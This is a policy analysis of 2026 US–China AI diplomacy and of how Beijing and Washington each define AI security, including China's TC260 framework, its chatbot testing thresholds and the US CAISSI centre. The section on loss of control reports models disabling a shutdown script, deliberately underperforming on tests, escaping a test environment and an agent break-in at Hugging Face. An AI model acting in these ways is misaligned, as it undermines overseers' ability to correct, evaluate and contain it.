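# What the United States and China mean by AI "security", and whether they can jointly restrict dangerous AI capabilities

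## What the two governments have agreed so far

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a government dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). They also agreed to create a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Two months later President Donald Trump announced that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The AI passages of the September announcements do not require either government to test a model, delay it or keep it off the market. Whether the two could take on such duties together depends partly on what each counts as AI security, and translation makes this harder to establish because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security".

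The talks mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced one such model, Claude Mythos, which had found previously unknown software flaws, and said it would not release the model generally. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, calls this the turning point in the effort to restart official talks. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could harden their systems against the attacks Mythos made possible. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

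Developers learn what a model can do from capability evaluations, structured tests in which testers score how far the model gets on tasks such as finding flaws in a program. A developer's options after a worrying score depend on how it distributes the model. Anthropic could keep Mythos on its own computers and choose the users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. MacCarthy and Schonander, who call such models open-source, point out that users can change them without the developer's knowledge, so the original safeguards may not survive. They write that almost all Chinese models are open-source, while the leading American companies have tended to keep their strongest models closed.

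Most of what outsiders know about the diplomacy comes from readouts, the summaries each government publishes of its meetings. Each side chooses what to include, so a phrase that appears in only one readout may just be that government's preference. A phrase that appears in both was probably negotiated.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Official talks on AI between the two countries began badly in May 2024, when delegations met in Geneva to discuss military applications. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander blame this mismatch for the discussion drifting into politics and trade. But China may equally have included those officials because it already wanted to complain about trade restrictions.

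In 2024, only contact between the presidents produced a result. Joe Biden, then the US president, and Xi each declared that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this took little bargaining. Each government already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, and neither made its conduct depend on the other's. The negotiators settled only when and where to announce it. That makes such statements easy to agree on, but it also leaves neither side with a way to hold the other to its word.

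Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the outcome as a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have since used for their relations in general. Officials from the two countries described the agreement on AI differently. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between the two governments. In remarks reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke first of promoting the development of AI, then of improving its governance and serving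 the welfare of the international community. He did not mention nonstate actors or any other threat.

Over the summer, American specialists disagreed about what the dialogue should be for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, did not expect arms control but thought the governments could build a crisis-management mechanism and define red lines around matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report both views, considered even Triolo's version too ambitious. They wanted technical staff from each government to compare their methods of assessing and reducing risk, without trading concessions. They thought red lines and limits on release might come up eventually, once the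 two sides had rebuilt a minimum of trust.

Expectations in China were less optimistic. Asia Times reported before the Washington summit that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared Beijing was gaining an advantage in AI. They expected Washington to further tighten its controls on Chinese AI development.

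### Two accounts of the September agreement

The dialogue began before the presidents announced it. The two delegations discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations, held in the United States on the weekend before Xi's arrival. China Daily published a report on the discussions from the state news agency Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), on 21 September. Three days later, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong described the session as the two countries' first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description covers only the new arrangement and excludes the Geneva talks.

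Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is three sentences long. Xinhua published the Chinese account, which is about as short, on 26 September in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

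| | White House fact sheet, quoted by The Korea Times | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| Its task | to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | to exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

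Apart from the name of the technology, the two versions match almost word for word. Both use "risks and benefits", in that order. The phrase has a settled Chinese form, 风险和惠益, which a photo caption repeated two months later in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should take up next. The phrase is broad enough for American officials to talk about attacks by criminals and terrorists, and for Chinese officials to talk about access to the technology and its development, without either having to accept the other's list.

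US and Chinese accounts differ on whether the two governments agreed on a new name for the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because, he says, the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", and he wants all US documents to use the new term. The White House announced that Xi had agreed to it too, but Xinhua reported no such agreement and used "artificial intelligence" throughout its report. On 20 November, Trump claimed that Xi also likes the term. Four days later Caixin, a Chinese business publication, was still calling the forum 中美人工智能对话, the "China-US AI Dialogue".

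The difference is harmless in a forum that only exchanges views, because the Trump administration uses "SI" to mean what everyone else calls AI. It would matter in a text that restricted something, because researchers have long reserved "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. A limit on "SI" could cover every AI product on sale or only machines that may not exist yet, so the negotiators would have to state in the text which meaning they intended.

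There is a smaller difference in how the two governments described the next meeting. The White House promised an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times thought probably meant the presidents' meeting at that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua announced a "round" of the dialogue in November. If The Korea Times is right, a conversation between Trump and Xi would be enough to meet the White House's description, whereas Xinhua's would require the officials to meet again.

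Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the incident channel. The September texts come closest to the modest exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended. They also include part of Triolo's crisis mechanism, but none of McGuire's constraints.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

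The officials who lead the trade negotiations also lead the AI dialogue, Bessent for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China. They jointly chaired the September session, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese press report, and preparations for the next one went ahead within the same trade mechanism. They are of comparable rank and both have influence with their presidents, which corrects one of the faults of the Geneva talks. The arrangement does less to provide expertise. MacCarthy and Schonander had heard a rumour that China would send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and they quoted Triolo's warning that political weight helps only if both sides also bring specialists in cyber operations, AI and intelligence.

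Whether they did so in September is not public. Neither the Commerce Ministry's account in Global Times nor press coverage of the session lists the agencies that took part. Which agencies attended matters because of the planned agenda. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews.com. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Finance officials can host a conversation about testing, but neither side would learn anything from it without the people who run the tests.

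The two countries have observed a truce in their tariff dispute since 2025, and at the September summit they extended it to 10 January 2027. The core understanding, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, is that the Trump administration holds off new technology curbs while China keeps critical minerals flowing. Chips are central to both trade and AI because the United States withholds them from China through export controls and developers need them to train frontier models.

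MacCarthy and Schonander argued that export controls should stay out of talks on AI risk, and that the United States should not consider offering more powerful chips in return for Chinese limits on open models. McGuire, who favours much tougher controls, agreed that the two subjects should be kept separate. The governments instead put both subjects before the same two men. One can defend this on practical grounds, since trade gives the officials a reason to keep meeting, and a negotiator who controls tariffs has something to offer when a purely technical exchange stalls. But a quarrel over chips or minerals can also hold up the work on AI risk, and Chinese officials have a reason to suspect that an American safety proposal is a trade measure in disguise.

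On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department thus helped write a restriction on Chinese AI in the same month that he was preparing a dialogue with China on AI risk. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

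The two governments seem to be handling military matters separately from the AI channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would speed up work on military crisis communications, and listed this as a separate item. The division is not strict, however, since it was Bessent who later told the press what the presidents had agreed about AI in military decisions.

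### From reluctance to joint guardrails

Until the autumn, Trump argued against restraint. In the weeks before Xi's visit, he asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that they would keep their lead over China. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he said of AI before the summit, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added on social media that this was China's position too. Xi's public remarks that week do not support that claim. He called on both countries to ensure that AI development stays "always under human control", which is a vague demand for some kind of management.

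Trump still said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, but he agreed to the incident channel at the same meeting. He evidently saw no conflict between the two, and a channel for reporting incidents does not slow research.

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting, held while the dispute over chips was fresh. According to China's readout, as summarised in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". There was no mention of AI chips in the readout, and the White House had not yet issued its own.

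Trump announced the guardrails the next day, during a long appearance in the White House briefing room. He again said he preferred the term "super intelligence", then added, "Problem is, it may be too super." He said he and Xi were therefore going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, called this a new move from a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. It found no details about what the guardrails would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country.

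Trump had hinted at the change on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when Fox News reported him as saying that both leaders wanted regulations. Domestic events may also have influenced him. NPR reported the announcement in the context of a series of US technology outages, which had ended with Trump replacing the White House's cyber director, and of opposition among midterm voters in both parties to unrestrained data centre building. These circumstances make the change easier to understand, but they are not evidence of what he and Xi said to each other.

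The most specific detail came from Bessent, who told CNBC on the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. It is unclear whether this commitment is one of the guardrails, all of them, or something separate. Like the nuclear statement of 2024, it is something each government could adopt without asking the other to give anything up. Guardrails on the models would be harder to agree on, because they would affect the competition that Trump repeatedly promised in September to leave alone. For now, the basis for the term "guardrails" is his account of a private conversation.

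### The round due in November

The next session of the officials' dialogue was still due before the end of November. On 24 November Caixin reported only that it would take place that month. UDN reported that both sides had formally confirmed a meeting for the 27th, and that the two teams had already been in contact several times about the agenda and participants. UDN's report deserves some caution because it also says the governments agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas both governments' published accounts mention November.

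The date fell in a poor week for trade relations. On the 25th Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners, including 20 per cent on China, and on the 26th the Chinese Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". But VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that China had just extended by two months its suspension of a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons.

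As of 4 December, no news reports had emerged that the dialogue met on 27 November or any other day that month, or that it was postponed. The officials may have met without publicity, or a ministry may have posted a notice that the press did not cover. But the lack of coverage is some evidence that they did not meet, because Chinese state media reported the September session within days. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before the trade truce expires on 10 January.

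## How Beijing defines AI security

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an English translator has to choose between them. English-speaking specialists usually distinguish the two: AI safety concerns a system's own errors, unintended behaviour or escape from human control, while AI security concerns threats that involve AI. A Chinese author can make the same distinction by describing the danger.

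China's national standard for chatbots and similar services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has the word *anquan* twice in its full title. Translators for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the first as part of "cybersecurity" (网络安全) and the second as "safety", in the subtitle "Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services". "Basic Security Requirements" would have been equally accurate.

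Officials' stock phrases raise the same difficulty. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that China puts equal emphasis on "development and security" and wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", in the English wording of Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). The usual Chinese versions, 发展和安全并重 and 安全、可靠、可控, use the same word, *anquan* (安全), for both "security" and "safe". The choice of English word matters because Chinese officials use *anquan* for much more than accidents and attacks, following a doctrine that Xi announced in 2014.

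### Overall national security

Xi set out the "overall national security outlook" (总体国家安全观) on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Communist Party's new National Security Commission. He named eleven fields: political, territorial, military, economic, cultural, social, technological, information, ecological, resource and nuclear security. He treated political security, which means above all the party's continued rule, as "fundamental". Official lists now contain about twenty fields, including AI.

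The National Security Law of 2015 turned the doctrine into legal duties for the state. Its provisions on culture require the state to keep the leading position in ideology, and its provisions on technology require it to develop core technologies that China controls itself. The Chinese term therefore covers both chatbots that give politically unacceptable answers and dependence on foreign chips, though an American engineer would probably not call either an AI security problem.

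Under the doctrine, an official who wants to treat a new AI problem as a matter of national security will nearly always find a heading for it on the list. The doctrine does not require every official to worry equally about everything listed.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest Chinese list of AI risks is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 published it on 14 September 2026, eleven days before the White House announced the dialogue with China. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, guided the drafting, and that two research bodies in its field took part along with companies and other institutes.

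The framework is not law, but regulators can measure companies against it, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described version 2.0 as showing how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. It seems right to read its successor the same way. It is good evidence of what counts as a risk in the Chinese system, but weaker evidence of what China's leaders would give up to reduce one.

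TC260 sorts the risks into three classes by where they arise.

Inherent risks (内生安全风险) come from flaws in models, algorithms, data, and the computers and supply chains behind them. TC260's list of model risks includes invented answers, hidden instructions from attackers and unreliable safeguards. On safeguards, TC260 shares MacCarthy and Schonander's worry about open-source models and adds that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also objects that the makers of closed models set the rules on their own and that outsiders have trouble auditing them.

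Application risks come from use and misuse. TC260 gives separate headings to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, and to embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving vehicles. Under a third heading, on AI's effect on cybersecurity, TC260 warns that attackers can now launch complex operations by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules may fail.

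Derivative risks (衍生安全风险) are the wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, up to AI escaping human control. OhmyNews' Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* highlights several risks from across the framework that have little to do with how capable a model is: illegal content that threatens the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", "information cocoons" in which users see only what suits them, damage to cultural diversity, and strain on carbon targets.

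### Loss of control, from speculation to incident reports

Chinese drafters have worried about loss of control since TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), which presented it as something that might happen in the future. According to Digi24's *Cum se pregătește China pentru riscul ca inteligența artificială să scape*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, the drafters could not rule out that AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In version 2.0, a year later, they added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and they made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

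In version 3.0, TC260 no longer treats loss of control only as a distant possibility. It now lists taking system permissions without authorisation, deceiving evaluators, hiding abilities and refusing users' instructions among the ordinary defects of models. A box of examples describes models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, models that noticed a test and deliberately did worse, and models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last example fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the box cites only "industry reports", readers can learn from it what the drafters take seriously, but not how often such things happen.

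The drafters also added a warning to the preface that models already show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that it is an open question whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed human control. In the principles, they commit to studying shared norms for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险).

Version 2.0, from 2025, contains the passage on deliberate misuse most relevant to talks with Washington. China Daily reported that it listed loss of control over the knowledge and capabilities behind nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The stated reason was that developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science of such weapons. Here "loss of control" means people obtaining dangerous knowledge, not a machine disobeying. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at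 Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the phrase for AI in Chinese writing. It proposed two dimensions: something stops working according to rules or human wishes, or humans lose the ability to manage it. A treaty clause against "loss of control" would need to specify the behaviour it covered.

Wen sums up the other changes between versions in the CCTV interview. The first version concentrated on inherent and application risks. The second added derivative risks, such as effects on employment and ethics, along with principles for trustworthy AI. The third responds to agents, whose actions online now have consequences in the physical world. The second version also reorganised the safety advice to follow a system's life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from the European standards bodies' expert in China. Version 3.0 keeps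 that approach, with separate guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI.

### Countermeasures

TC260 combines technical measures with management. Companies should grade each risk by where they use the AI, how capable it is and how many people it reaches, then match the precautions to the grade. OhmyNews counts five grades. For agents, it describes controls under which each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a human approves high-risk operations, and the operator withdraws the agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision with some tolerance for mistakes.

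Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that the checking should happen in three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, acknowledged that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. The lack of guardrail testing is significant because guardrails are meant to stop a model from helping with a cyberattack.

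China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters. A May 2026 policy from the CAC and two other agencies already names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

### What a chatbot has to pass

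The generative AI standard, GB/T 45654-2025, shows more concretely what Chinese regulators have learned to measure. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies have good reason to follow it. Under China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. The provider can assess its service against the standard.

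The 2025 text grew out of TC260-003, a technical document that the committee issued in February 2024. The figures below come from the 2024 document, so a provider filing today would need to check them against the 2025 text. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "core socialist values", includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and encouraging separatism, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial offences, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for specialised services such as medical advice.

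Before training, the provider inspects each source of data and rejects any with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful content. It filters the data it has collected, then takes samples to check how much of that material remains. Next it compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination.

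The provider must also write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others. It puts a random sample of these questions to the model and has the answers judged by people, by keyword matching and by a classifier, a program trained to recognise unacceptable content. Two further sets, of at least 500 questions each, test whether the model refuses when it should and answers when it should.

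| Check | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, inspected by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to the test questions | 1,000 questions for each of the three methods | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
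| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. The questions in that bank have to cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and revolutionary heroes. A provider therefore has to build a model that discusses politics acceptably, which is harder than building one that avoids the subject.

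TC260-003 also asks providers to be wary of AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no number of test questions or pass rate for these risks. A provider could meet every figure in the table without finding out whether its model can break into a power company's network. The 2023 rules also don't cover systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a dangerous model can exist in a laboratory before the filing requirement applies to it.

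### Development as a part of security

Chinese officials rarely mention security without development. In its framework, TC260 calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and describes preventing risk as where the work starts and where it returns. Controls are meant to make continued development possible, although the phrase "equal emphasis" suggests a balance between two competing aims.

If a country becomes less secure by falling behind, then anyone who holds back its technology threatens its security. TC260 says this outright in clause 2.1.4(c), on supply chains. It accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to obstruct development and cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. TC260 lists this among the inherent risks of AI, in the same class as invented answers and deceptive models. The clause has appeared in some form since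 the first version, so TC260 did not add it for the talks with Washington. American chip controls are the obvious target, although the text does not name the United States.

One could object that an embargo is a foreign government's decision and not inherent to AI in the way that a software flaw is. Chinese drafters can answer that an operator whose supplier withdraws chips or software updates can end up with a system that fails or that nobody can repair. But this applies only to supplies that a system already depends on. It does not explain why refusing to sell China the newest chips in the first place would make Chinese AI less safe, unless one already accepts that national strength is part of safety.

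The framework raises uneven access to AI again under cyberattacks, where it warns that unequal AI development upsets the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace. By that reasoning, the exclusion of Chinese organisations from Anthropic's Project Glasswing looks like a security problem. Anthropic limited access to Mythos to keep a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, but from a Chinese defender's point of view, the limit left foreign companies able to repair flaws that Chinese companies could not yet see.

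The pairing also explains why Beijing has responded coolly to American proposals to slow AI development. When reporters asked Guo in September about such calls from US technology leaders, he spoke of stronger safeguards and better regulation, and added that no single country or company could devise effective solutions. In Xinhua's report, he did not endorse a slowdown. A restriction that stopped Chinese companies from catching up would count as a loss of security under Beijing's definition, even if it also removed a real danger.

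### Disagreements within China

Chinese institutions describe AI security in the same terms, but they do not all fear the same thing. Outlook India reported two examples from September 2026. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, a danger that any country's models could pose. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. An agreement on testing would address Wang's concern, but Chen might prefer stronger Chinese defences or stronger Chinese models.

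Among technical bodies, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology stays closest to the official formula. In *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), the academy writes that industry can develop well only with a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel". Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, starts from the worst case in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), using the Chernobyl disaster as his metaphor and faulting earlier research for treating AI like any other social risk. He recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. Both positions are compatible with "development and security", but Weng's gives a regulator more reason to stop a project.

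The international relations scholars Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue against modelling AI governance on nuclear arms control. They think the comparison ignores differences in how the two technologies work and cause harm, and that a Cold War picture of two superpowers leaves out everyone else. Qi Haotian (2025), in *超越二元论*, sorts relations between countries by how large a risk is and how easily they can identify it. He expects cooperation to be harder when countries perceive the size of a risk differently, because they will then differ in how much they want to cooperate and what precautions they take. Qi's point may be more useful to negotiators, because it suggests starting with dangers that both sides can observe and whose size they agree on.

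*非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a group of essays from Tsinghua's security institute, treats the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminal groups as a problem in its own right. The essays followed discussions in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation. One essay asks whether China and the United States can contain this misuse together, which is very close to the aim Bessent described in May of keeping models away from nonstate actors. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, went further at a forum that Lianhe Zaobao covered in *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*. He called loss of control a challenge for all humanity, not a contest between the two countries.

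Agencies also have their own interests in how China defines AI security. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interpreted the annual updates as a way for the CAC, the internet regulator, to keep its influence through TC260 while other bodies represented China abroad. Because the CAC also polices online content, its list of AI risks is likely to include content risks.

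### Safety and censorship

A critic could conclude that "AI security" is a euphemism for censorship. The best evidence for this view is in the testing rules, where regulators set detailed pass rates for political content but, in TC260-003, none for help with weapons, even though such help could kill people. If Chinese officials brought this definition into a joint text, American signatories might inadvertently endorse political controls on speech as a safety measure. A Chinese model might also earn excellent "safety" scores because it avoids discussing the party's critics.

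The extreme risks can be separated from the rest of the framework, because TC260 describes them in their own clauses and in technical terms. A person's view of socialism does not affect whether a model disabled its shutdown script, hid an ability from its testers or attacked an outside network. Two governments could copy those descriptions into an agreement and leave out the ideological ones. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ in how they frame and prioritise them.

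The reply is right about the list of dangers. But the difference in priorities that Tse concedes is a larger problem than it may appear, because it determines which tests exist. Chinese providers have years of practice testing for forbidden content, but the CAC's own technical centre admits that guardrail testing is incomplete. The planned standard for agents could narrow that gap if it came with measurable requirements on dangerous behaviour.

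A single clause can also mix technical security with political control. TC260 defines an injection attack partly as one that makes the model bypass its guardrails and produce "illegal information" (违法信息), which under Chinese law includes political speech that is legal in the United States. Testers from the two countries could agree that a model should refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but they would disagree on whether it should answer honestly about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

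## How Washington defines AI security

Since 2025 the US government has spoken much more of AI "security" than of "safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in focus from concerns such as giving AI systems human values to concerns such as protecting them from cyberattacks.

American officials use "security" for four aims. The first is to stop people from using AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons. The second is to keep China from getting American models and chips. The third is to protect users from Chinese models, which might contain hidden flaws or help hackers. The fourth is to keep the United States ahead of China in AI, because officials believe that the lead itself protects the country. Beijing could share the first aim, but the other three are directed at China.

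### From safety institute to super intelligence centre

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Chinese regulators, by contrast, put political content first in their tests.

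The centre changed its name again after Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Trump also asked officials to develop a possible new legal definition of the term within 60 days. The term's scope could therefore change while American negotiators are discussing it with China.

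Apart from the new vocabulary, the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the one that the U.S. Department of Commerce issued in 2025. The centre's staff are to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
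- assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
- look for "malign foreign influence" and security flaws in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden means of access or control;
- coordinate evaluations with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and ensure US dominance of international standards.

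The small office therefore has to both measure danger and promote American technology. If its experts joined the talks with China, they would have instructions to resist foreign regulation. The word "demonstrable" also leads them to focus on harms they can already measure. Loss of control is not among the examples, although the centre's research blog covers cheating in AI agent evaluations.

Observers disagreed about how much the first renaming changed. Carvao (2025) thought it marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Testing did continue, and by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier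 AI National Security Testing*. But Carvao was right about the priorities. Of the five focus areas NIST (2026) listed for the centre in March, two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, and a third was tracking competition with China. The other two were secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

The centre also has little money or independence. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that the centre had no permanent director and that its officials now informally answer to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others hope that being closer to Trump will bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

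In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Yet NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after that instruction. A Chinese official could easily suspect that the White House allows the centre to publish only on Chinese models, though one report is not enough to show this.

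### A classified test for cyber capabilities

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the most sensitive decision to an intelligence agency. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies develop a classified benchmark for making that decision. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order creates no licensing requirement and does not mention biological or chemical weapons.

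Trump's stated policy in the order is for the government and private companies to harden their computers, protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and cultivate advanced AI capabilities. He presents the cybersecurity work as strengthening both national security and "our global AI dominance".

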